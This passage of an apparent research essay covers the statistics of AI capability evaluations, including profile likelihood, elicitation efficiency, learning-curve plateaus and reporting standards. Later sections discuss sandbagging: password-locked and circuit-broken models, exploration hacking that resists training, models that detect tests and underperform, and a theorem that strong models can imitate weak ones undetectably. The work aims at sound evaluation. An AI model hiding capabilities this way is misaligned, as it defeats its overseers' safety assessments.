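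No analysis of the 40 successes can tell apart the pairs on the flat stretch of the likelihood, because nothing the evaluator observes differs between them. A flat likelihood alone would not be enough to show this. Wasserman gives an example with a list of fixed, unknown numbers between 0 and 1, where a coin flip decides whether each number is revealed or hidden. The likelihood is the probability of the coin flips, so it is the same whatever the average of the list. Yet doubling the sum of the revealed numbers and dividing by the length of the list gives a good estimate of that average, because the revealed numbers change when the list does.

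### Adding a measurement of *e*

Physicists get around this with a second measurement. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018) lists a detector's efficiency at finding its signal among the standard examples of a nuisance parameter. Experimenters measure the efficiency separately, then combine that measurement with the main one in a single likelihood.

An evaluator can do the same with an experiment on model organisms. Take the estimate from the previous section, an *e* of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. If the error follows a bell curve, the evaluator multiplies the likelihood of the 40 successes by the likelihood of that estimate. For a given pair, this adds a penalty of

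((0.80 − *e*)/0.10)²

to the measure of misfit. An *e* of 0.70 costs 1, an *e* of 0.60 costs 4, and an *e* of 0.20 costs 36. The evaluator can still pair a high θ with a low *e*, but now has to pay for it.

| Candidate θ | Best *e*, unmeasured | *W* | Best *e*, measured | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.00 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
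| 40% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.61 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 33 |

The profile now has a real peak at 20%/0.80 = 25%. A quick way to get an interval is to combine the relative errors. The score has a standard error of 14% of its value and *e* has one of 12.5%, so θ has one of

√(14.1² + 12.5²) ≈ 19%

of 25%, or 4.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives an approximate 95% interval of 16% to 34%. Reading off where *W* itself crosses 3.84 gives 17% to 36%. The second interval sits slightly higher because θ is the score divided by *e*, and dividing by a small number stretches the top more than the bottom.

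If the evaluator instead treats 0.80 as exact and holds it fixed, the likelihood ratio gives 19% to 32% for the same measurement. In the lecture notes *Profile likelihood*, Breheny (2025) calls this the plug-in likelihood and warns students not to confuse it with the profile likelihood, in which the best *e* changes with θ. The plug-in interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about *e*. The method of Berger and Boos gave a much wider interval, 15% to 49%.

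Berger and Boos's upper end is so much higher because their method combines two extreme values without penalizing the combination. A θ of 49% requires both a success rate near the top of its interval and an *e* near the bottom of its own. Either could happen, but both together are very unlikely. The profile adds a penalty for each, and even the smallest possible total puts *W* at about 11 for a θ of 49%, nearly three times the threshold. A worst-case bound over a stated range doesn't penalize any *e* in the range, which is why its upper end is higher still, at 52% for a floor of 0.5. The narrower profile interval has a weaker guarantee, though, because it relies on Wilks's theorem, which needs a large sample. Berger and Boos's argument doesn't need one as long as its two intervals are valid.

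Adding test tasks narrows the quick interval only a little. With unlimited tasks, it would still run from 19% to 31%, because all of the remaining uncertainty comes from *e*.

Cousins warns that multiplying the profile likelihoods from two experiments is unreliable, and recommends combining the full likelihoods before profiling. Suppose an evaluator has two sets of 200 test tasks, the model solves 40 tasks in each, and the same organism study supplies *e* for both. Multiplying the two profiles would count that study twice, as if two teams had measured *e* independently, and would give a margin on θ of 6.5 percentage points when it should be 7.8.

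### An error in the calibration goes straight into θ

The test score can't correct a wrong measurement of *e*, because any *e* above 0.2 can match the score exactly with a suitable θ. The profile always peaks at the score divided by the measured *e*, so if the measured *e* is twice the true one, the estimate of θ is half the true θ.

Suppose the real model hides its ability better than the organisms did, and its *e* is only 0.5 while the organism study keeps giving values around 0.80. The true θ is then 40%. Over many repetitions of both studies, the nominal 95% interval would contain 40% only about a third of the time, and nothing in the fit would reveal the problem. With unlimited test tasks, coverage would fall to about 15% because the interval would shrink around the wrong value.

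The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. An evaluator who thinks the real model could resemble either an ordinary password-locked model or a circuit-broken one has two guesses about *e*, say 0.95 and 0.2. Averaging them to 0.58 would give a θ of about 35%, which neither guess supports. A likelihood that allows for both would have one peak at a θ of 21% and another at 100%, and the interval could split into two pieces. Acero and colleagues list such rival solutions among the reasons the threshold of 3.84 can be wrong.

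### How often do the intervals contain the truth?

The best evidence for a case like this one comes from Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*. They simulated searches for rare particle decays. A detector registers an average of *eμ* + *b* events, where *μ* is the signal rate the physicists want, *e* is the efficiency and *b* is the background of unrelated events. To measure *e*, the physicists feed a known number of simulated events through the analysis and count how many survive. (A model organism plays the same part in a capability evaluation.)

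In one set of simulations, the true *e* was 0.85 and the physicists estimated it from 100 events. Rolke and colleagues varied the signal and background rates between 0 and 10, simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination, and checked how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true signal rate. Coverage was close to 90%, though very slightly low in places and somewhat high when the signal was weak. They report similar results from more than 25,000 parameter combinations across all their models. These results are fairly encouraging, because their event counts were mostly smaller than the 40 successes in our example.

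The intervals became much less useful when the measurement of *e* was poor.

| True *e* in standard errors | Simulations with no upper limit | Coverage in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 90% |
| 3 | 8% | 92% |
| 2 | 35% | 96% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% |

A short calculation explains why some intervals have no upper limit. If *e* shrinks towards zero while the signal rate grows to keep their product the same, the only penalty is for moving *e* away from its measured value. That penalty never exceeds the square of the measured *e*, expressed in standard errors. If the measured *e* is less than 1.64 standard errors above zero, the penalty stays below 2.71, the threshold for a 90% interval, so no signal rate is too high to be included. When the true *e* is three standard errors above zero, about 9% of measurements come out that low, close to the 8% in the simulations.

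θ can't exceed 100%, so in a capability evaluation the upper end would go to 100% instead of disappearing. In the running example, this happens once the standard error of *e* reaches about 0.3.

Rolke and colleagues excluded simulations that produced no limit from their coverage figures, because they reasoned that a physicist would publish no interval in those cases and would reconsider the model of the efficiency. Excluding them is reasonable if the physicist then reports that there is no limit. But an evaluator who keeps changing the assumed distribution of *e* until the software returns a limit is using a different procedure, and the simulations don't measure how often that procedure gives a correct limit. Rolke and colleagues recommend a new coverage study whenever somebody applies the method to a new problem.

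The 2024 review by Cousins and Wasserman supports profile likelihood under ordinary conditions but gives an example of how it can be overconfident with small counts. Suppose a telescope records 10 events while pointing at a possible source and 2 events in the same time while pointing elsewhere. The background rate is the nuisance parameter. Profile likelihood, using Wilks's theorem, puts the evidence for a source at 2.41 standard deviations, which means a 0.8% probability of seeing an excess this strong by chance. A standard exact method gives 2.07 standard deviations, or 1.9%. The exact method is too cautious because counts are whole numbers and it rounds in the safe direction, so the right answer is probably between the two.

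When the theorem is in doubt, researchers can find the threshold by simulation, and the method Acero and colleagues describe would carry over to the running example. For each candidate θ, the evaluator takes the *e* that fits best with it and uses that pair to simulate thousands of studies, each including both the 200 tasks and the organism experiment. They calculate *W*(θ) in every simulated study and replace 3.84 with the value that 95% of the results fall below. The candidate stays in the interval if *W*(θ) from the real study is below this threshold.

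The remaining weakness is that the best-fitting *e* isn't the true one. To see how much this matters, Acero and colleagues used an artificial experiment with an expected count of

80 − 15 · sin δ ± 10,

where the physicists want the angle δ and don't know whether the last sign is plus or minus. The standard threshold gave intervals that covered too often for every δ. When the researchers assumed a plus sign in their simulations, coverage was exact if the sign really was plus and particularly poor if it was minus. Simulating each sign half of the time did better, and choosing the sign that best fitted the observed count did better still, although some errors remained. In his telescope example, Cousins checked two settings and found that simulation at the best-fitting background gave the right error rate in both.

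A smooth, symmetrical profile does not replace such checks, because it describes only one data set and coverage depends on all the data sets the study could have produced. Herold and colleagues found a model of dark energy in which the profile for the real data was nearly parabolic around its lowest point, as the theory predicts, but simulated data sets indicated that Wilks's theorem did not hold.

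Wasserman also describes universal inference, a method that needs neither large samples nor the other conditions. The analyst estimates all the parameters from one half of the data and then tests each candidate value on the other half, with a stricter threshold of 6.0 instead of 3.84. In a textbook case with normally distributed data, the resulting margin is about 1.4 times as wide as it needs to be. Universal inference could protect an evaluator when the usual threshold is unreliable. It couldn't help in the evaluation with an unmeasured *e*, where any valid interval usually has to reach 100%.

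### One unknown for every task

So far a single *e* has applied to all 200 tasks. Elicitation helps with some tasks more than others, but giving each task its own *e* and profiling over all 200 values produces an absurd result.

In such a model, the chance of solving a task is θ times that task's *e*. For each of the 40 solved tasks, the best-fitting *e* is 1, and the task contributes a factor of θ to the likelihood. For each of the 160 unsolved tasks, the best-fitting *e* is 0, which explains the failure perfectly whatever θ is, and the task contributes a factor of 1. The profile likelihood is therefore

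*L*ₚ(θ) = θ⁴⁰,

which is highest at θ = 100%. Applying the usual threshold gives an interval from 95% to 100%. The evaluator would announce with great confidence that a model which solved a fifth of the tasks can do nearly all of them. The true θ could easily be 20%, with full elicitation on every task.

A single free *e* made the profile flat, which at least shows the evaluator that information is missing. With 200 of them, the fit can account for every failure by adjusting the extra parameters, so it gives a precise but wrong answer. The worst-case bound avoids this error because it would still include everything from about 15% to 100%.

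Statisticians have known a milder version of this problem since 1948, when Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that an estimate can stay wrong however much data one collects. Suppose an evaluator runs a model twice on each of *n* tasks, gets a numerical score each time, and wants to estimate the variance σ² between runs on the same task. The tasks differ in difficulty, so each has its own unknown average score.

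The profile likelihood replaces each unknown average by the mean of the two runs. If a task's scores are 0.3 and 0.5, the mean is 0.4 and each run is 0.1 away from it. But the two runs determined that mean themselves, so they are closer to it than to the true average. In general, the squared distances for one task add up to

(*y*₁ − *y*₂)²/2,

which is σ² on average. Over *n* tasks, the total is about *n*σ². The profile likelihood divides it by the number of scores, 2*n*, and arrives at σ²/2, half the true variance. More tasks don't help, because each brings its own unknown average along with its two scores.

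Standard errors based on this estimate would be 29% too small, and nominal 95% intervals would have about 83% coverage. Dividing by *n* corrects the estimate, because each pair of runs contains only one independent difference. Breheny points out that the same bias appears in any regression and matters only when the number of nuisance parameters is large compared with the number of observations. It is therefore not a concern for a single shared *e* with its own calibration.

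When *e* differs between tasks, the usual approach is to assume that its values come from a common distribution and average over it. The evaluator then has to estimate only the distribution's centre and spread. Wasserman mentions such models as one of the few cases where statisticians routinely average instead of profiling. Averaging removes the absurd result above, but the evaluator still needs a separate measurement of the average *e*.

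### What happens at *e* = 1 or with no successes?

*W* also behaves differently when a true value lies at the edge of its range. Suppose that *e* is unmeasured and the true *e* is 1, so that θ is 20%. If the model scores below 20%, a slightly lower *e* fits the score, so *W* is zero at the true θ. If it scores above 20%, no allowed *e* is high enough to fit the score, so *W* is positive. *W* is therefore zero in about half of such studies. Herold and colleagues describe the same pattern for parameters that cannot physically be negative.

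The threshold of 3.84 is then too generous, and the interval covers the truth in about 97.5% of studies. A threshold of 2.71 would restore 95% and raise the lower end from 14.9% to 15.6%. (Its square root is the 1.645 that Imbens and Manski use for the same reason.)

With a measured *e*, the edge at *e* = 1 can cause errors in the other direction. If the true *e* is 1 and the test is very long, *W* at the true θ is positive when the model scores slightly above its true rate or when the organism study gives an *e* below 1. In a quarter of studies both happen and the penalties add up, which lowers overall coverage to about 94%. With 200 tasks and a standard error of 0.10, as in the running example, coverage stays at about 95%.

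Very low scores are more troublesome. If the model solves none of the 200 tasks, the likelihood-ratio interval for its success rate ends at 0.96%, about half the 1.9% that the Wilson formula gives. If the true rate were 1%, the model would solve nothing in 13% of studies, and the interval would miss the true rate in all of those studies. Its overall coverage would be about 85%. Rolke and colleagues saw the same problem with zero counts. Without a correction, one version of their nominal 90% interval contained the true signal rate less than 68% of the time for some settings. They fixed it by extrapolating from the limits for counts of one and two, which they admit is rather ad hoc. Since many tests of dangerous skills produce scores near zero, evaluators should not use the standard threshold there without checking it by simulation.

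The claim that a model has none of a capability (θ = 0) is harder still to test. θ is then at the edge of its range, and *e* has no effect on the score, so the data can't determine *e*. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, treat boundaries and parameters that the data can't determine as two of the main cases where standard likelihood theory fails. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) studies tests in which both problems can occur together, and the distribution that replaces Wilks's is considerably more complicated.

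### Averaging over *e* instead

Bayesian statisticians would start from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of *e* and θ is before the test, and average the likelihood over it instead of looking for the best-fitting *e*. The result is a probability distribution for θ, which is easier to explain to a decision-maker than a confidence interval.

When somebody has measured *e*, the two approaches roughly agree. With the organism study's measurement of *e* (0.80 ± 0.10) and a uniform prior on θ, 95% of the probability for θ lies between about 18% and 38%. The profile gives a range of 17% to 36%.

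Without a measurement they can give very different impressions. Suppose the evaluator knows that the success rate is exactly 20%, so there is no sampling error, and uses flat priors, in which every θ from 0 to 1 and every *e* above some floor is equally plausible. The probability density of θ is then proportional to 1/θ, because a lower θ is compatible with a wider range of *e*. For a success rate between 19% and 21%, a θ of 25% requires an *e* between 0.76 and 0.84, while a θ of 100% requires one between 0.19 and 0.21. The first range is four times as wide, so a θ of 25% gets four times the weight.

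If *e* is at least 0.5, θ can be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and the value that it stays below with 95% probability is

20% · 2^0.95 ≈ 39%.

If *e* may be as low as 0.1, θ can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the corresponding value is

20% · 5^0.95 ≈ 92%.

The test result is the same in both cases, but changing only the evaluator's assumption about the lowest possible *e* more than doubles the 95% limit.

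The shape of the prior matters as well as its range. With the floor of 0.1, the flat prior on *e* puts the median of θ at 45%. If the evaluator thinks values of *e* are plausible in proportion to their size, the median falls to 33%. If they treat every doubling of *e* as equally plausible (so that 0.2 to 0.4 gets the same weight as 0.4 to 0.8), it rises to 60%. Somebody could defend any of these priors, and no number of test tasks would show which was best. Herold and colleagues note more generally that where the likelihood is flat, the result of averaging can depend strongly on the prior.

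Cousins's lectures describe an extreme form of this in physics. Some physicists used a flat prior with no upper limit for the signal rate and a bell curve cut off at zero for the efficiency. The average is then infinite, because efficiencies near zero are compatible with a wide range of very high signal rates. People who calculated it numerically sometimes got a finite answer and didn't notice the problem. For a capability score, the 100% cap on θ prevents an infinite result, but if the prior allows *e* near zero, the cap strongly affects the answer.

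Acero and colleagues explain that averaging guarantees coverage across a hypothetical set of experiments whose nuisance parameters follow the prior, but not necessarily for the one true value in the actual experiment. With the floor of 0.5, for example, the limit of 39% would be right in 95% of those hypothetical experiments. But if the model's true *e* is 0.51, its θ is just above 39% and the limit is wrong in every repetition of the study.

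There is some disagreement about how useful averaging is when coverage is the goal. Wasserman thinks it helps in a few special cases but isn't useful in general. Cousins would like physicists to calculate and report both the profile and the average, to learn from experience when they differ. He quotes a suggestion by defenders of averaging that if the two answers are precise and far apart, the profile is probably at fault. They would be right about the absurd θ⁴⁰ above, but for the unmeasured *e*, the average looks too precise. When a flat profile from 20% to 100% is reported next to a median of 45%, the reader can see that the 45% came from the prior.

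## Does a score that has stopped rising show a ceiling?

The most common argument for an upper limit on capability does not require a value for *e*. The evaluator adds fine-tuning data until the score stops rising, then concludes that the score has reached the model's limit. Suppose the model in our example reached its 20% this way, with a fresh set of 200 tasks at each step.

| Training examples | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
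|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.6% | 17.3% | 19.6% | 20.0% |

(In whole tasks, that is about 25, 35, 39 and 40 solved.) A simple curve with a ceiling is

score = *A*(1 − exp(−*x*/τ)),

where *x* is the number of training examples and *A* is the ceiling. After τ examples, the model has covered about 63% of the distance to the ceiling. With *A* = 20% and τ = 100, the curve matches all four scores.

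To see which other ceilings the data allow, the evaluator can profile over τ, as one would over *e*. A ceiling of 25% fits best when τ is about 170. The predicted scores are then 11.1%, 17.3%, 22.6% and 24.8%, and *W* is 4.1, slightly above the threshold of 3.84. The 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 16.3% to 24.8%, and with 2,000 tasks per score it would shrink to about 19% to 21%. An evaluator could easily mistake this interval for the ceiling for an interval for θ.

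### A second stage too small to see

Now suppose the true curve has a second, much slower stage:

score = 0.20(1 − exp(−*x*/100)) + 0.40(1 − exp(−*x*/100,000)).

At 800 examples the new term adds 0.3 percentage points, while the standard error of a score from 200 tasks is 2.8 points. This curve fits the four scores about as well as the first one (*W* is 0.02), but its ceiling is 60%. Distinguishing a true rate of 20.3% from one of 20.0% would take about 60,000 test tasks, and even then a one-stage curve with a slightly higher ceiling would also explain the result.

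A curve with no plateau also fits. If the score rises by 2.5 points each time the number of examples doubles, *W* is only 0.7.

| Curve | Score at 800 | at 8,000 | at 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two stages | 20% | 23% | 45% | 60% |
| Same gain per doubling | 21% | 30% | 39% | none below 100% |

Training on ten times as much data would give the evaluator fairly good evidence against the third curve, but it would not distinguish between the first two, because 20% and 23% are about one standard error apart on 200 tasks.

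The narrow interval therefore comes from the assumed shape. The one-stage formula cannot rise again after it flattens, so choosing it ruled out a second stage. If a second stage can have any height and any speed, the profile is flat from 20% to 100%. The lower end of the interval barely moves, staying at about 16% even if the evaluator assumes only that more training never lowers the model's true success rate.

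Data can bound some other quantities from one side only. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives the number of peaks in a distribution as an example. A sample can justify 95% confidence that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are at most three without assumptions about the distribution's shape, because another peak could always be too small for the sample to reveal.

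Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing animals, because they must infer how many they never caught. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example in which they catch 100 different animals over six rounds of trapping. If the animals' chances of being caught in any one round are spread evenly between about 1% and 76%, the biologists probably missed 22. If there are instead three kinds of animal, with chances of 16%, 45% and 69%, they probably missed 15. Both assumptions predict exactly the same proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on, so catching more animals wouldn't show which is right. In a second example, two standard assumptions make nearly identical predictions about the catches but imply 83 and 156 missed animals. Tasks that the model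 could solve only after far more training are like the animals that are hard to catch.

### Where would a slow second stage come from?

A simple model of learning in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) produces the two-stage curve. At each step, a learner meets one of many possible situations and may master it. The score is the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation and not forgotten it. The shape of the curve then depends on how often each situation occurs.

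Suppose a model masters a situation after one encounter and forgets nothing. There are 20 common situations, each making up 1% of tasks, and 40,000 rare ones, each making up one task in 100,000. The model can't learn the remaining 40% of tasks at all. The chance that *x* training examples include a particular common situation is 1 − 0.99^*x*, which is almost exactly 1 − exp(−*x*/100). Adding up all the situations gives the two-stage curve above. The first 800 examples cover practically all the common situations and about 320 rare ones, which add 0.3 points to the score.

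Many real skills probably have a long tail of this kind. For example, software has a few familiar types of security hole and many unusual ones. An evaluator has to use knowledge of the field to judge whether the tail is large enough to matter, since the first 800 examples provide almost no evidence about it.

A plateau can also reflect the training method. If *w* is the probability of mastering a situation and *u* the probability of forgetting it, a version of the same model levels off at *w*/(*w* + *u*). With *w* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4, the plateau is 20%. Training that cut *u* to 0.1 would raise the plateau to 50% for the same learner on the same tasks.

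Learning curves have no standard shape that an evaluator could assume. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a study of 121 datasets in which 86 of the curves fitted one of the candidate formulas well. An exponential formula fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13.

### How far can fitted curves be trusted?

Extrapolation over moderate distances can work well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training models on mathematics problems. They described the success rate after an amount of compute *C* by an S-shaped curve,

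*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*_mid the compute that achieves half of the total gain, and *B* the steepness. For a model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. The later scores followed the prediction closely.

The same study shows that a fitted ceiling may be a poor guide to what the model can do. When the researchers raised the numerical precision of the calculations in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. An evaluator with only the less precise version could have seen a smooth curve with a stable plateau 9 points below what the model went on to reach. The choice of training objective also moved the ceiling, while several other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Khatri and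 colleagues add that methods that look better on a small budget can be worse on a large one.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), other researchers compared this S-shaped curve, which has a plateau, with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which doesn't. They fitted both to the first part of two training runs, and both fitted so well that they were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued the runs to almost twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics kept closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. The study's theoretical explanation for the good fits is that reinforcement learning gradually shifts the model towards strategies that work, and either formula approximates that shift over a limited range.

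On one mathematics competition, training raised the model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts. The single-attempt score can therefore stop rising below the success rate an attacker would get by making many attempts with the original model.

Instead of relying on a fitted ceiling, a report can give the score at the largest budget tried and the slope there. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) found that small changes in the data shifted all the parameters of a fitted curve together, including the limit for unlimited data, even though the curve predicted well. It recommends reporting the error and the slope at the full dataset size. In our example, the last doubling of the training data raised the score by 0.4 points, with a 95% margin of about 8 points either way, so the score could still be rising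 steeply.

Medical researchers have to decide how long a plateau must last. In some cancer studies, the share of patients without a relapse stops falling after a few years, which suggests that the remaining patients are cured. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging this by eye can overestimate the cured share, because the plateau means little unless the study ran long enough. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) recommends that researchers first consider what doctors know about patients' long-term prospects, then check the curve to see whether relapses were becoming rarer before the plateau began. Similarly, an evaluator who knew that some skills take 100,000 examples to learn would see that 800 examples are too few to show a ceiling.

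### When does a plateau carry weight?

Clymer's essay for Redwood Research gives three conditions for treating failed fine-tuning as evidence that a model lacks an ability. The training must cover whatever might be holding the model back, its signal must penalise underperformance, and the training must remove the underperformance it penalises.

When there are few tasks, the ones used for fine-tuning may not cover the behavior that lowers the test score. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for fine-tuning and five for testing. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system, and the model does badly on it. If the model holds back only on collusion, the fine-tuning did not train against that behavior. A random split puts any given task in the test set 50% of the time, and both of two related tasks there 22% of the time. The usual argument that training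 and test tasks come from the same source doesn't help, because it requires many tasks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on the tasks in question was the most effective way to restore hidden performance, but that training on some tasks could fail to restore it on others when the model was underperforming selectively. Training the model to comply with harmful requests wasn't enough either. For open-ended work such as research, evaluators may have no good example answers to train on.

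A model may also treat the training text differently from its own. Language models can often tell when they didn't write text attributed to them, so a model could imitate human solutions during training and still do badly when it writes a solution itself. One remedy is to splice human passages into the model's own output at irregular points, so that it can't predict whose text comes next.

The training signal depends on people's ability to recognise or demonstrate good work. Human demonstrations may be a poor guide to the model's best strategy. Clymer's example is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Demonstrators can compensate to some extent by spending a week on something the model does in five minutes. Reinforcement learning can search for strategies that no human would suggest, but it may miss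 good ones if there are very many to try. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a plateau caused by a limited training signal when more demonstrations from a weak model stopped helping, although the password-locked model could do far better with its password.

There is a fairly good argument that training removes underperformance it penalises. "Don't hold back" is a simple rule, and a few examples are often enough to teach a model a simple rule, such as not refusing. The argument is weaker if the model holds back so rarely that its average loss hardly changes. It may also fail for abilities that weren't trained directly. A model might be able to learn from experience over a month of work because it learned to do so over days, and developers may have no way to train it on month-long tasks.

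Clymer recommends testing the argument on models that researchers have made to underperform in several different ways, and thinks a few varied cases would help a lot. So far, fine-tuning has restored nearly all of the lost performance in ordinary password-locked models but less than a fifth of it in the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, where an evaluator would have seen a low, flat curve.

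Even if all three conditions hold, the slow second stage could still occur. The conditions concern abilities that the model already has but isn't showing, whereas a gain that requires 100,000 examples may well be a new ability learned from the training. Such a gain still counts towards θ if the claim is about attackers with 100,000 examples.

### A model that holds back on purpose

A score can also stop rising because the model is resisting the training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that researchers can train models to resist reinforcement-learning elicitation.

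Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that tests of behaviour can establish only lower bounds on capability. They say there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its best, and that more training or better tools may turn a failure into a success. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task could also learn what it lacks while working on the task. They accept that fine-tuning might defeat sandbagging where people can supply training data, such as on known software vulnerabilities, but it can't do so for kinds of vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet.

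Barnett and Thiergart say that more thorough evaluation can't overcome this limit under current methods. In October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* proved that, under certain assumptions, no amount of testing can show that a model lacks an ability. The paper describes a model by the inputs the model can tell apart. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can ignore its extra distinctions and give the same replies as the weaker model, so someone who sees only the replies can't tell the two apart. In our example, a model able to solve 120 of the 200 tasks could give the same answers as a model able to solve 40, both on those tasks and on any further test.

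The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, including any random numbers used in writing the reply, so the model carries no memory from one question to the next. It also assumes that the stronger model has information about how the weaker one behaves and can compute its replies. The proof shows that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists, but not that a real model could find or follow it, or would be inclined to. Real models distinguish between inputs in a noisy, gradual way, and it is unknown how far the result extends to them.

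If a model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, the evaluator has some chance of noticing, but less than one might hope. Any pattern of answers could also come from some honest model, so the evaluator has to assume something about which mistakes an honest weak model makes before calling a pattern suspicious.

From this, the paper concludes that a safety argument that infers a missing ability from behaviour alone must assume the model is cooperative, which in Mahran's terms means that it passes whenever it can. As with the flat profile for an unmeasured *e*, an outside assumption is needed to distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that hides it.

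The theorem applies to tests of a fixed model, and fine-tuning changes the model. Each point on an elicitation curve comes from a different version. Any of those versions could be imitating a weaker model, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that the imitation survives training. Whether it does is the question in Clymer's third condition, and only experiments can answer it. Harder tests and better prompts do leave the model unchanged, so a flat score across many of them is no evidence against an exact imitation.

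Another way to change the model is to add random noise to its weights, as Tice and colleagues did in work that *What Lies Beyond Perception* discusses. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark when the model had been instructed to underperform. Two password-locked models also improved. However, Le and colleagues recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance by adding noise to theirs, so performance can be hidden even when noise doesn't raise the score.

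### Claims about a particular attacker

The usual reply to these arguments is that few decisions require proof that an ability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit. If the claim is about attackers who can collect at most 800 training examples and are no more skilled than the evaluator, we can assess it directly from the 20% score and its interval of 15% to 26%, whether or not the curve would rise again at 100,000 examples.

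The reply is good within the range of budgets that the evaluator tried, but it gets weaker beyond that range. The three curves that fit the data predict scores from 20% to 30% for attackers with 8,000 examples, and from 20% to 45% for attackers with 100,000. Running the experiment with 8,000 examples would settle that case better than any choice of curve. Where the experiment is too expensive, as it may be with 100,000 examples, the evaluator must again assume the curve's shape.

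An attacker-specific claim also assumes that the model performs as well for the evaluator as it would for the attacker. This is reasonable if the model only lacked good prompts or training data. It fails if the model recognises tests and underperforms only on them, or if somebody at the developer built in a password and later sells it to an attacker, who would then need no training examples.

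## What should an evaluation report say?

Readers of a capability score can't tell a weak model from weak elicitation unless the evaluator describes the elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose. The standard draws on feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills, though many would carry over to fields such as cybersecurity. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The total measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can still earn full marks.

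Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The developer must identify the model version tested, name the active safeguards and describe any attempts to get around them, and list the elicitation methods. To get full credit for the list, the developer must also describe the fine-tuning data and the resource limits, such as the maximum number of tokens. McCaslin and colleagues point out that mentioning only "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than describing the data and method.

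They also recommend testing the model with and without its safeguards. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. The training that removes refusals may have damaged the second version, in which case testing only that version would have lowered *e*.

Other criteria require confidence intervals, the number of test runs, and either results under alternative conditions or a statement that nobody tested any. One of the invented examples in the standard reports the same model three ways:

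| Setup | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| Better scaffold | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| Better scaffold, higher resource limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

In another invented example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If that rule applied here, the result from the standard setup would count as such evidence, with an interval that ends more than 7 points below the threshold, but the result from the strongest setup would not. Each interval covers only the sampling error of its own setup.

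STREAM doesn't require an estimate of how much capability the elicitation missed. Developers describe what they did, and readers judge whether it was enough. That is reasonable when nobody has measured *e*, but few readers could estimate *e* from a statement such as "six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks".

### What European rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, covers both how developers elicit capabilities and what they report. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Following the Code is voluntary, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's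 enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing capabilities and of deception by the model. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use. The Code also calls for adequate time and computing power, and gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

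They then have to explain to the AI Office, the EU body that receives their reports, how they elicited the model and why they consider the risk acceptable. The explanation must include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold and a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and other uncertainties.

The Code doesn't set the size of this margin, but a worst-case calculation can show which values of *e* a given margin covers. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its target capability reaches 45%. In the running example, the upper end of the score's interval is 26.1%, so the threshold is 1.72 times as high. This margin is enough if *e* is at least 1/1.72 ≈ 0.58.

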